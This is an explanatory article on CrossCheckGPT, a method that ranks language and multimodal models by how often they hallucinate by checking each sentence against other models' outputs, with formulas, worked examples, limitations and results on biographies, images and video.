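# CrossCheckGPT: ranking AI models by how often they hallucinate, without reference answers

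## Comparing how often models hallucinate without reference answers

CrossCheckGPT ranks AI models by how often they hallucinate, meaning that they write something plausible that contradicts their input or established fact. It applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to multimodal models that take images, audio or video as well as text and reply in text. Most such rankings score each model's output against reference answers, which are correct answers or descriptions prepared in advance. CrossCheckGPT doesn't need them, because it checks each sentence a model writes against other models' output for the same prompt.

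*CrossCheckGPT* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method in a preprint dated 22 May 2024. Its seven authors came from the University of Cambridge, Tsinghua University, the Thai financial group SCBX and its technology arm, SCB 10X. Guangzhi Sun of Cambridge and Potsawee Manakul, listed at SCB 10X, are joint first authors. Manakul also led the work on SelfCheckGPT, the 2023 method that CrossCheckGPT builds on, and Adian Liusie and Mark Gales are authors of both papers. In December 2024, CrossCheckGPT appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in the *Workshop on Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models* rather than the main programme.

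### Hallucination and reference answers

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Sun and colleagues use a wide definition, under which an output is a hallucination if it seems credible but is inconsistent with the context or contradicts established knowledge. Examples include a biography with the wrong birth year and a caption that mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major venues from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It argues for a stricter definition, under which only a confident wrong answer is a hallucination, and a model that writes "I am not sure, but maybe 1921" has expressed uncertainty instead. It also divides confident errors by whether any rewording of the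 question or change of instructions or settings produces the right answer. If so, the model had access to the fact but misapplied it; otherwise, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible.

How a benchmark treats uncertainty makes a large difference to its results. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to models that had no documents or tools to consult, and instructed them to answer only if confident. A grading model compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the heating value of coal coke the reference is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so that "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The hallucination rate is then

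i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partly correct ones and a the number of questions that the model declined. Correct answers do not enter into it. A model that gets 60 questions out of 100 right, 4 partly right and 6 wrong, and declines the other 30, has a rate of 6/40, or 15%. If it had guessed wrongly at those 30 its rate would be 36/40, or 90%, although it knows exactly as much. The best-informed model need not, then, be the one that hallucinates least. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the revised version that the benchmarking company launched in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the start of November, 68%, while the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belonged to Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

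Writing references for questions about images takes more work. For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected about 1,500 questions about pictures. For each question, human annotators wrote out the relevant facts and marked those that a satisfactory answer must contain. A language model then judges each response by checking for missing essential facts and for contradictions. One question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and what year it was new. A response that gave 1939 for the model line and 1945 for the engine itself failed because the annotators' list has 1949. The judge can still make mistakes when it has references. Its estimates of how many essential facts a response covered had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with those of human raters, where 1 means that both put the responses in the same order.

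Sun and colleagues start from the problem that somebody has to do this work again for each new kind of prompt. Jackson and colleagues partly solve it by having a program draft questions from authoritative sources, which people then only review, so they can add new topics quickly. But this method requires questions with one short, exact answer, such as a date or a name, and the program discards the rest. For example, it discarded a question about a copper mine's output at a given copper price because the question was ambiguous. A request to describe a video in one paragraph has many correct answers, so a reference would have to include everything a model might reasonably mention. Otherwise, the grader couldn't tell an invented detail from a true one that the annotator left out.

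### SelfCheckGPT

Without a reference answer, one source of evidence is the model's own replies. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is based on the idea that a model which knows a fact will tend to repeat it when asked again, whereas invented details will tend to differ between replies. Replies can differ because a language model normally picks each next word at random from a range of candidates, each with its own probability. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, and higher temperatures give less likely words a better chance.

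The procedure begins with the response under examination, which in the *SelfCheckGPT* experiments the model wrote at temperature 0. The user splits it into sentences and then sends the same prompt to the same model again, twenty times in the experiments, at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues tried several ways of comparing the sentences with these further replies. In the version on which CrossCheckGPT builds, a judge, again a language model, receives one reply and one sentence and answers Yes or No to the question whether the reply supports the sentence. Yes counts as 0 and No as 1. The score of a sentence r is the average of these verdicts over all N replies:

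S(r) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

where x₁ is the verdict on the first reply, x₂ the verdict on the second, and so on. If fifteen replies out of twenty fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75 and is probably an invention. The average over its sentences gives a score for the whole response. Sun and colleagues, who use SelfCheckGPT as the baseline for their own method, average once more over all the prompts in a test set and so arrive at a single number for the model.

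Manakul and colleagues had a different aim, which was to find errors. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 biographies of people with Wikipedia articles, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand for accuracy. The scores separated false sentences from true ones considerably better than methods based on the probabilities the model gave its own words, and were also better at ranking the passages by how factual they were. This was useful because the makers of commercial models often do not disclose those probabilities. But one model wrote all 238 passages, so the experiment could not test whether a score of 0.3 means the same for one model as for another.

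### Why the scores do not compare models fairly

It does not mean the same thing. For example, suppose the prompt asks for a passage about a chemist born in 1912, and the sentence being checked states the chemist's year of birth.

| Model | Year in the response | Year in twenty further replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1921 (wrong) | 1921 in all twenty | 0 |
| B | 1912 (right) | 1912 in fourteen, no year in six | 0.30 |
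| B at a higher temperature | 1912 (right) | 1912 in nine, no year in seven, a wrong year in four | 0.55 |

Model A gets a perfect score despite being wrong, because it makes the same mistake every time. Model B's response is correct, but six of its further replies discuss the chemist's career and omit the birth, and a reply that omits a fact does not count as support for it. Model B is therefore penalized only because its replies vary. At a higher temperature the penalty nearly doubles, although the response is still correct and the model's knowledge hasn't changed. A developer could improve a model's place in such a ranking by turning the temperature down. When Sun and colleagues turned it up, SelfCheckGPT scores rose by as much as 35%.

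Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) conclude in *SAC3* that self-consistency, the agreement among several replies of one model to the same prompt, is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. In their examples, ChatGPT consistently gave the wrong answer when asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and a model denied every time that 3691 is prime, though it gave the factors as 7 and 13 once and as 7 and 19 another time. ChatGPT also answered a question about a US senator correctly at temperature 0 but gave several wrong answers at a higher temperature, so checking the model against itself would have flagged the correct answer.

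Failures like these make the method somewhat less accurate at finding errors in one model's output, though it may still be well worth using for that purpose. They do more damage to a ranking. If one model tends to be more repetitive than another, it has an advantage on every prompt, and a longer test set will not average that advantage away. Sun and colleagues therefore describe SelfCheckGPT scores as "not directly comparable across different models".

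### Checking one model against others

Zhang and colleagues had already used a second model to deal with errors that a model repeats. Their method, SAC3, adds two steps to the self-check. It first rewords the question. The model that had denied that 3691 is prime answered correctly when asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", so in Kim and colleagues' terms, it had originally misapplied its knowledge rather than lacked it. SAC3 also puts the original question and its rewordings to another model, the verifier. A language model then judges whether each new question-and-answer pair is equivalent in meaning to the original pair. The score is the share of pairs that are not equivalent, and an answer counts as a hallucination if its score passes a preset threshold.

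Zhang and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a correct one. On two sets of yes-or-no questions, this was 99.4% and 97.0%. One of these sets is rather easy because it contains only prime numbers, so a verifier that always said yes would always be right. The results on two sets with open-ended answers, 88.0% and 77.2%, are probably a better guide. They are 13.8 and 6.7 percentage points higher than those of self-consistency. So comparing models with one another is an older idea than CrossCheckGPT, but Zhang and colleagues used it to judge single answers, whereas Sun and colleagues want to rank whole models.

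CrossCheckGPT keeps SelfCheckGPT's judge and averaging but takes its evidence from other models. The model being scored is the target model, and the others, the evidence models, receive the same prompt. In the version closest to SelfCheckGPT, each evidence model writes several passages, and the judge decides whether each passage supports each sentence of the target's response. Agreement between the target's response and those of other models is called cross-model consistency. In the chemist example, model A can no longer get a perfect score by repeating itself. If the evidence models mostly write 1912, its sentence about 1921 scores close to 1, and model B's sentence scores much lower. Some passages will still leave out the year of birth, and each of these counts as a failure to support the sentence. But as long as the evidence is the same for all targets, that penalty falls equally on every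 target that states a year. The target's temperature also matters less, because it now affects only the response and not the evidence.

The method assumes that independent models seldom invent the same thing but often agree on what is true. There is some reason to believe this. If two models each picked a birth year blindly out of fifty plausible ones, they would pick the same year one time in fifty, and several models would hardly ever all agree. But models do not pick blindly, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models with similar training data or a common ancestor may well make similar mistakes. If most of the evidence models had learned the year 1921 from the same mistaken web page, model A would again score close to 0 and model B would be penalized for giving the right year. The abstract of *CrossCheckGPT* on the NeurIPS website makes a weaker claim than the preprint does, saying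 that the distribution of hallucinated content differs from one system to another. This allows two models to invent the same thing, provided that it is not equally common in both.

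## Computing a CrossCheckGPT score step by step

A CrossCheckGPT score is an average over all the sentences a model writes. Each sentence gets a score between 0, if all the evidence backs it, and 1, if none does. The calculation takes six steps:

1. Choose the prompts, the target models to rank and the evidence models that will check them. The same model may do both jobs.
2. Send every prompt to every target and keep one response.
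3. Split each response into sentences.
4. Check each sentence with the help of the evidence models, which gives the sentence its score.
5. Average the sentence scores within each response, then average the responses over all prompts.
6. Rank the targets, lowest score first.

Each prompt in *CrossCheckGPT* is a short, open-ended request for a passage about a named person or a one-paragraph description of an image, video or sound recording. All models ran at temperature 1, with a cut-off that removed the least likely words at each step.

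The averaging in step 5 weights every prompt equally, however long the response, so one unsupported sentence adds 0.25 to the score of a four-sentence biography but only 0.10 to that of a ten-sentence one. Each sentence also gets a single verdict. If a target writes that a chemist was born in Leeds in 1912 and studied at Oxford, and only Oxford is wrong, the whole sentence may count as unsupported. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in SelfCheckGPT and note that other researchers split sentences into single facts before checking them.

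### CrossCheck-explicit

Step 4 has two versions. CrossCheck-explicit, the one closer to SelfCheckGPT, uses a judge model to compare each sentence with evidence passages, which are the evidence models' own replies to the prompt. The judge answers the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?", and Yes again counts as 0 and No as 1. The judge works only with text, even when the prompt was a picture, so a fairly small model is enough. For the biographies, Sun and colleagues used Mistral-7B, which had given the best results of the open models they tried.

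The score of a sentence r is

C(r) = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_M u_M) / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + w_M n_M)

where M is the number of evidence models, n₁ is the number of passages the first of them wrote, u₁ is the number of those passages that fail to support the sentence, and w₁ is the weight of that model. With equal weights, the score is simply the share of all passages that fail to support the sentence.

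When a target is also an evidence model, some of the evidence used to check it is its own. For the images, all nine targets were evidence models and wrote ten descriptions each, so before weighting, a ninth of the evidence on each target came from the target itself. A model that repeats its mistakes therefore keeps a small part of the advantage it had under SelfCheckGPT.

### Weighting the evidence models

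Some evidence models hallucinate more than others, and a strong target could lose points because weak evidence models don't know what it knows. Sun and colleagues therefore give more weight to the models with lower SelfCheckGPT scores:

w_j = exp(−S_j/T) / (exp(−S₁/T) + exp(−S₂/T) + … + exp(−S_M/T))

Here S_j is the self-check score of evidence model j over the whole test set, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. T controls how unequal the weights are, and is separate from the sampling temperature a model uses to generate text. Sun and colleagues set T to 0.1, the value that worked best on the biographies. At that setting, a model whose self-check score is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight, and one whose score is 0.2 lower gets 7.4 times as much. A much larger T would make the weights almost equal.

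In this invented example, evidence models A and B have self-check scores of 0.20 and 0.40, so their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Each writes four passages about the same person, and the target model's response has two sentences.

| | A's passages that fail to support it | B's passages that fail to support it | Weighted score | Unweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
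| Sentence 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Whole response | | | 0.42 | 0.56 |

For sentence 1, the weighted score is (0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 2) / (0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 4), or 0.06. Half of B's passages count against the sentence, but they raise the score only slightly because B's weight is just 0.12.

The formula uses consistency as a measure of reliability, but a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose A has a low self-check score because it repeats the same wrong birth year in every passage. The target's sentence gives the right year, and all four of B's passages confirm it. This true sentence scores 0.88, whereas equal weights would give it 0.50. CrossCheckGPT was meant to keep a model from benefiting when it repeats its own mistakes, but this weighting can give an evidence model more influence for doing so.

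Such errors may matter more as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models of different sizes factual questions and looked for cases where all fifteen further replies repeated the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many of these fully consistent ones, or slightly more. The consistent errors also tended to differ between models. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong. These differences are a good reason to check models against one another without letting any one model dominate the evidence.

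Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning on, so their extra consistency came partly from more correct answers. The benchmarks consisted of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so the effect could be smaller for biographies or image descriptions.

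The weights can become concentrated in one model. Using the self-check scores that Sun and colleagues report for their video experiments, the formula gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro between a half and two thirds of the total weight among seven evidence models for descriptions of what happens on screen. The share depends on whether its self-check score comes from silent video or from video with sound. For descriptions of the sound, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest CrossCheckGPT score of any system, 29%, when it received both picture and sound, but its self-check score was 49%. With that self-check score it would get about 4% of the weight, and more than half would go to LTU, an audio model with a self-check score of 22% and a worse CrossCheckGPT score. The weighting can therefore also undervalue a good evidence model, because Gemini's descriptions varied a good deal and still agreed best with the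 evidence.

### CrossCheck-implicit

CrossCheck-implicit does without evidence passages. Each evidence model receives one sentence from the target's response, along with the name, image or video that the sentence is about. The prompt warns that the sentence might be inaccurate and asks for a list of possible errors. In the case of a chemist born in 1912 whom the target describes as born in 1921, the list might include the birth year. The judge then receives the sentence and the list, and answers Yes or No to whether the sentence contains any inaccurate information. This time Yes counts as 1. The score of the sentence is

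C(r) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_M y_M

where y₁ is the verdict based on the first evidence model's list, and the weights are the same as before. The judge is needed because a model that has been asked for possible errors may well name some in a true sentence too. But the judge has only the list to go on, and if an evidence model confidently objects to a true statement, the judge has no image or passage with which to correct it.

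Sun and colleagues compare this version to a panel of judges. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had three models from different companies grade each answer independently, then combined the grades by voting or averaging. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than the much larger GPT-4 did alone, at less than a seventh of the price. CrossCheck-implicit also combines independent verdicts from several models, but its evidence models have to rely on what they know or can make out in the image. Verga and colleagues' judges had a reference answer for each of these questions and only needed to recognize a match. A panel can also contain fewer independent opinions than members, as Kohli (2026) found for nine leading models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

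### Cost

The explicit version needs many more model calls than the implicit one. For the biographies, eight evidence models wrote twenty passages each, so every sentence needs 160 calls to the judge. The implicit version needs 16 calls per sentence, eight for analyses and eight for judgments. If a target model wrote as much about the 238 people as GPT-3 did for *SelfCheckGPT*, scoring it would take about 305,000 judge calls with the explicit version, or about 30,500 analysis and judge calls combined with the implicit one.

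The real difference is probably less than tenfold, because an explicit judgment is a one-word answer from a small text model, while an implicit analysis is a longer text, for which the evidence model may have to process an image or a video again. The eight models also write about 38,000 evidence passages for the 238 people that can be used to check any number of targets, whereas an analysis of one target's sentence cannot be reused for another. The weights depend on self-check scores, so the weighted implicit version still requires each evidence model to write several passages per prompt.

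Fewer passages might be enough. When Manakul and colleagues reduced SelfCheckGPT's samples from twenty to four, the correlation between its ranking of the biographies and the human ranking fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. If four passages per model were also enough for CrossCheckGPT, each sentence would need 32 judge calls.

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) save money on question answering by first checking a model against itself and consulting a second model only when the result is unclear. With a strong second model, this avoided 13.5% to 28% of the consultations and kept 95% of the improvement. The shortcut is reasonable for finding errors but poorly suited to ranking models, because a model that always repeats the same mistake would pass the self-check, and its answer would never be checked against the second model.

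### Choosing a version

Sun and colleagues recommend CrossCheck-explicit when the models' average self-check score is high and CrossCheck-implicit when it is low. The explicit version produced better rankings on biographies, descriptions of sound and descriptions of video, where the averages were 41%, 40% and 42%. The implicit version did better on images, where the average was 17%. The researchers reason that a high average indicates an open-ended task with many possible responses, and the explicit version's many passages can cover much of that range. On a narrower task, the implicit version's direct question may help an evidence model concentrate on the relevant part of the input.

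This account is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The rule comes from the same four tasks that illustrate it, and only one of them had a low average. Sun and colleagues give no threshold, and any value between 17% and 40% would fit their results. The average also depends on the temperature at which the models write, so a developer who uses a lower temperature might choose the other version for the same task. On the sound and video tasks, CrossCheckGPT was judged against a measure that checks whether human-written descriptions support each sentence. The explicit version makes the same check against other models' descriptions, which may have given it an advantage on those tasks, though not on the biographies, where the measure was a set of other benchmarks.

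### True details and omissions

CrossCheck-explicit can score a true detail as badly as an invented one, because a passage counts against any fact it omits. If a target correctly writes that a chemist played the cello, but none of the 160 passages mentions a cello, the sentence scores 1. If 16 passages confirm the cello, the sentence still scores 0.9 with equal weights, because the score is an average over all the passages.

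Even careful people leave out much of what others include. Sun and colleagues had annotators write hallucination-free descriptions of videos, then compared different annotators' descriptions of 39 videos fact by fact. The other descriptions contradicted about 10% of the facts, and neither supported nor contradicted 25% of those about sound and 29% of those about the picture. More than a third of the facts would therefore fail a Yes-or-No test of support, most of them only because another annotator hadn't mentioned them.

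Methods that check claims against documents have the same problem. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked claims in biographies first against web search results and then against the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results had supported, and changing the source changed the ranking of the models. They also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two annotators agreed, the automatic check was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. An "unsupported" verdict is therefore much weaker evidence than a "supported" one, and CrossCheckGPT's score consists entirely of "unsupported" verdicts.

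A third verdict, for claims that are neither supported nor contradicted, would help. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) labels each claim as supported, contradicted or not supported, and finds that "not supported" is the most common label for every model and every set of prompts. One of the SelfCheckGPT variants that needs less compute ignores the neutral category, so its score depends only on how strongly a passage contradicts the sentence relative to how strongly it supports it. CrossCheck-implicit avoids part of the problem, since an evidence model with no information about the cello may not list it as an error. But the model is prompted to list possible errors, and some models will probably include anything they can't confirm.

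The opposite flaw is that a CrossCheckGPT score doesn't measure what a response leaves out. Nearly every passage will support the sentence "She was a chemist", so a target model that writes nothing else about the chemist gets a score close to 0. A model that adds ten true but less familiar facts will rank below it.

Amatya and colleagues saw this happen with a similar measure, the share of a response's claims that web search supports. One of the models they trained answered requests for biographies with a single short sentence and had the highest share, 37%, compared with 35% for the untrained model. But its responses averaged 0.4 supported claims, while the untrained model's averaged 12. Jafari and colleagues deal with omissions by also measuring recall, the share of important facts in retrieved documents that a response covers. This requires a list of facts the response should contain,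 which is close to the reference answers CrossCheckGPT is meant to replace.

If a target replies that it has no reliable information about the chemist, a biography does not support that sentence, so the judge should answer No. CrossCheck-explicit would then score an honest refusal as a hallucination, whereas the formula that Jackson and colleagues use for factual questions counts a refusal in the model's favour. A ranking by CrossCheck-explicit therefore favours short, familiar statements over both unusual detail and admissions of ignorance.

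### Video with sound

For a video with sound, CrossCheckGPT checks each sentence separately against descriptions of the picture and descriptions of the sound, because too few models could take both as input when Sun and colleagues did their experiments to provide enough evidence. It keeps the lower of the two scores, so a sentence counts as supported if either kind of evidence supports it. Suppose a target writes that a skateboarder explains how to land a trick. The descriptions of the picture may mention the skateboarder but can't include the explanation, so the sentence might score 0.9 against them and 0.2 against the descriptions of the sound. CrossCheckGPT would keep the 0.2, whereas an average of 0.55 would penalize the target for something that is only audible.

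Sun and colleagues use only the explicit version for this. The implicit version's scores averaged about 0.2 for sound and 0.5 for the picture, so the minimum of the two would usually have been the sound score.

The rule is lenient when the two kinds of evidence conflict. One of the videos shows a self-playing piano, and its sound can mislead a model into describing a person playing it. Descriptions of the picture would count against that sentence, but descriptions based on the sound alone might well mention a pianist. The rule would then use the score from the sound, because it is lower, and the hallucination would go undetected.

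## How closely the rankings match human and reference-based rankings

Sun and colleagues tested CrossCheckGPT on biographies, images and short videos. In each test they ranked a group of models by their CrossCheckGPT scores and compared the result with a second ranking, which they used as the standard. Only the image test used a standard based on errors labelled by people. Most of the models were small, and all dated from 2023 or early 2024, so the rankings themselves are out of date. The tests are still evidence of whether the method can rank models correctly.

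### Spearman's rank correlation

A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the order is identical, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. To get D, take the difference between each model's places in the two rankings, square it, and add up the squares. With nine models the formula becomes 1 − D/120. If two neighbours change places and everything else matches, D is 1 + 1 = 2 and the correlation is 0.983. If the best model drops to last place and the other eight each move up one, D is 64 + 8 = 72 and the correlation is only 0.40.

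Rankings of only a few models can easily agree by chance. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, two unrelated rankings of six models have a Spearman correlation of 0.829 or higher at most one time in twenty. The equivalent threshold is 0.600 for nine models and 0.564 for ten.

The main results below are in percent, so 98.3 means 0.983. Figures in brackets use the weights that favour self-consistent evidence models. CHAIR and POPE are image benchmarks. RefCheck checks sentences the same way as CrossCheck-explicit but uses a reference text as the evidence.

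| Test | Yardstick | Models | SelfCheckGPT | CrossCheck-explicit | CrossCheck-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Average of ten benchmark metrics | 10 | 66.5 | 77.4 (82.3) | 56.7 (56.8) |
| Images | Human labels | 9 | −10.0 | 75.0 (73.3) | 98.3 (98.3) |
| Images | CHAIR and POPE | 9 | 43.7 | 42.9 (47.1) | 50.4 (50.4) |
| Video, picture | RefCheck | 10 | 86.7 | (89.1) | (54.3, probably six models) |
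| Video, sound | RefCheck | 9 | 60.0 | (71.7) | (40.0) |

### Biographies

The prompts asked for a passage about each of the 238 people in WikiBio, the set of Wikipedia biographies that Manakul and colleagues used for SelfCheckGPT. The ten target models were open models with about 7 billion parameters, such as Llama-2-7B, Falcon-7B and Zephyr-7B, and eight of them also supplied the evidence. There were no human labels for these models' biographies, so Sun and colleagues based their reference ranking on the Hallucinations Leaderboard, a public website that compares models on many benchmarks. They ranked the models on ten of its metrics and averaged the ranks. The metrics cover areas such as trivia questions, common misconceptions, news summaries and dialogue, but not biographies.

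Weighted CrossCheck-explicit agreed best with this average, at 82.3%, compared with 66.5% for SelfCheckGPT and 56.7% for CrossCheck-implicit. The best single metric, accuracy on the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, reached 57.1%, which is surprisingly low given that each metric makes up a tenth of the average.

The metrics correlate so poorly with their own average because they often rank the models differently. Sun and colleagues report the correlations between nine of them, and 15 of the 36 are negative. The lowest, −0.72, is between TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and XSum, which here measures the factual accuracy of news summaries. XSum also had a correlation of −70% with the overall ranking, so models that summarized more accurately tended to rank lower overall. A different choice of ten metrics could have produced quite a different overall ranking. The 82.3% therefore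 shows agreement with one particular mix of benchmarks and is not an accuracy rate.

The figure is also somewhat inflated, because Sun and colleagues chose T, which sets how unequal the weights are, on this same data. The unweighted result of 77.4% does not depend on T, so it is the safer estimate. Weighting reduced D in the formula from about 37 to about 29, a small change for ten models. They also tried separate weights for each biography, but this made the results worse because self-check scores for a single prompt vary so much.

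In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues compared rankings on one benchmark at a time rather than a mix. They had eight models answer the benchmark's questions, scored the answers without the answer key, and compared the resulting ranking with the benchmark's own. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, CrossCheckGPT and SelfCheckGPT both reached a rank correlation of 76.2%. On the yes-or-no questions of HaluEval QA, which test whether a model can recognize a hallucinated answer, CrossCheckGPT reached 88.1% and SelfCheckGPT 31.0%. SelfCheckGPT may have done worse because it checks a model against itself, and a model can easily give the same wrong yes or no every time.

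Sun and colleagues judged individual biographies with RefCheck, using the Wikipedia text as the reference. They measured agreement by Pearson's correlation, which compares scores instead of ranks. CrossCheck-explicit reached 82.3% without weights, SelfCheckGPT 74.1% and CrossCheck-implicit only 18.3%. CrossCheck-explicit probably benefits from its similarity to RefCheck, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

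The CrossCheckGPT paper then reports a test with GPT-4 as an eleventh target, which has much more knowledge than the models checking it. Unweighted CrossCheck-explicit fell to 77.2%, barely above SelfCheckGPT's 76.1%. The weighted version, meant to limit the effect of weak evidence models on strong targets' scores, stayed at 82.2%. This is better evidence for weighting than the small gain in the ranking, though it comes from a single strong model.

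Sun and colleagues also divided the biographies into independent subsets, and CrossCheckGPT beat SelfCheckGPT on 90% of them. A result like this would occur by chance about 4 times in a million. But every subset used the same ten models, so the test shows that the advantage doesn't depend on which people the biographies are about, not that it would hold for other models.

WikiBio includes human labels for the passages that GPT-3 wrote. Sun and colleagues used them to test how well CrossCheckGPT finds errors, rather than how well it ranks models. With one evidence model at a time, its scores had a correlation of 55% to 63% with the human labels for whole passages. The best method based on word probabilities reached 36%.

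### Images

For images, Sun and colleagues used MHaluBench, a dataset for studying hallucination in image descriptions. Nine models, including LLaVA-v1.5 and InstructBLIP, served as both targets and evidence models. Two annotators labelled the 3,237 separate claims in 270 descriptions, 30 from each model, as factual or hallucinatory. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human ranking used for comparison orders the models by their average share of hallucinatory claims.

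CrossCheck-implicit scored 98.3%, which means that its ranking of the nine models differed from the human ranking only by swapping one pair of neighbours. CrossCheck-explicit scored 75.0%. UniHD, an existing method for detecting hallucinations in multimodal models' output, scored 33.3%. SelfCheckGPT scored −10.0%, which means that its ranking was almost unrelated to the human one.

The result looks much weaker against the second comparison ranking, which averages the models' ranks on CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR counts objects that a description mentions but the picture does not contain, and POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is there. CrossCheck-implicit's agreement with this ranking was 50.4%, below the 60% that chance alone can produce, and SelfCheckGPT was close behind at 43.7%.

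CrossCheck-implicit's ranking is almost the same as the human one, so the human ranking must also agree only moderately with CHAIR and POPE. The human labels measure something different from these two metrics. If a model describes a red car as blue, the annotators would mark an error, but CHAIR would not count one, because a car appears in both the picture and the description. POPE does not involve a description, and CrossCheck-implicit agreed more closely with CHAIR alone, at 64.7%. The human labels are the better standard for ranking models by how much they invent in descriptions.

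However, the annotators labelled only 30 descriptions per model. With a different 30, two models with similar error rates could easily swap ranks, so the 98.3% match is probably partly luck. Sun and colleagues also tried both versions of CrossCheckGPT before recommending the implicit one for tasks like this. A user who had chosen the explicit version beforehand would have got 75.0%.

Agreement was much weaker for single images. CrossCheck-implicit's scores had a Pearson correlation of 48.7% with the human labels, or 52.8% with weights, compared with 36.7% for UniHD, 35.2% for unweighted CrossCheck-explicit and 20.9% for SelfCheckGPT. A method can rank models well and still score individual descriptions unreliably, because errors in single scores partly cancel out in a model's average.

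### Changing the temperature

Sun and colleagues varied the target models' temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 on MHaluBench. SelfCheckGPT scores rose 35% at higher temperatures, enough to change the rankings drastically. CrossCheckGPT's rankings were more stable at every temperature, and the biographies showed a similar pattern.

A good hallucination score should still change a little in this test, because a model that picks less likely words more often may well make more mistakes.

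### Video and sound

No suitable dataset existed for video with sound, so Sun and colleagues built AVHalluBench. It has 175 clips from six existing datasets, averaging 14 seconds each. About half contain speech, a third contain music, and 29% have text on screen. Annotators watched each clip with its sound, then wrote one description of what they saw and another of what they heard.

Sun and colleagues gave the annotators drafts by Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V to help them cover as much as possible, and told them to write only objective details. This may have given Gemini an advantage, because it was also one of the models being evaluated, and annotators who have just read its draft are more likely to include details from it. The comparison of 39 clips showed that even with these drafts, annotators often left out details that others included.

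Seven models accepted video and six accepted sound, including three that accepted both. Sun and colleagues counted each of those three twice, once with a single input and once with both, which gave ten systems to rank on descriptions of the picture and nine on descriptions of the sound. They compared the results with those of RefCheck, which used the human-written descriptions as evidence. The abstract of *CrossCheckGPT* calls the resulting 89% a correlation with "human judgements", but this is only indirectly true, because people wrote the descriptions and a language model judged whether they supported each sentence.

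For the picture, CrossCheck-explicit reached a Spearman correlation of 89.1% and SelfCheckGPT 86.7%. With only ten systems, swapping two neighbours in a ranking can change the score by 2.4 percentage points, which is the whole gap, so this test gives almost no reason to prefer one ranking to the other. The gap was wider for sound, at 71.7% against 60.0%. CrossCheckGPT's advantage is also clearer for single clips, where its Pearson correlation with RefCheck was 78.6% for the picture and 68.1% for the sound, compared with 65.8% and 51.1% for SelfCheckGPT.

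CrossCheck-implicit's 54.3% for the picture is hard to compare with these figures because it seems to cover fewer systems. D is always even when there are no ties, so the nearest possible correlations with ten systems are 53.9% and 55.2%. With six systems, a D of 16 gives 1 − 16/35, or 54.3%. Sun and colleagues list implicit scores for six models that received silent video, and they left out Gemini 1.5 Pro because of a limit on requests. With only six models, a correlation of 54.3% could easily arise by chance. The 40.0% for sound would fit either nine systems or the five models that have implicit scores for sound.

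The experiments also show that a missing input can lead to hallucination. In one clip, a man in an entrance hall points at a mural. Without sound, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that he was explaining that he painted the mural to make the entryway look more inviting. With sound, it wrote that he was describing how a viewer's eye travels up the wall to a mirror. Over the whole dataset, Gemini's CrossCheckGPT score for visual descriptions fell from 31.7% without sound to 23.3% with it.

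The other two models that take both inputs also scored better with both, especially on sound. FAVOR's score on descriptions of the sound fell from 66.7% to 35.2% (lower is better) when it also received the picture. Seeing where a noise comes from should help a model identify it, but part of the improvement may be automatic, because CrossCheckGPT keeps the lower of two scores for systems that receive both inputs.

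### Later tests of video with sound

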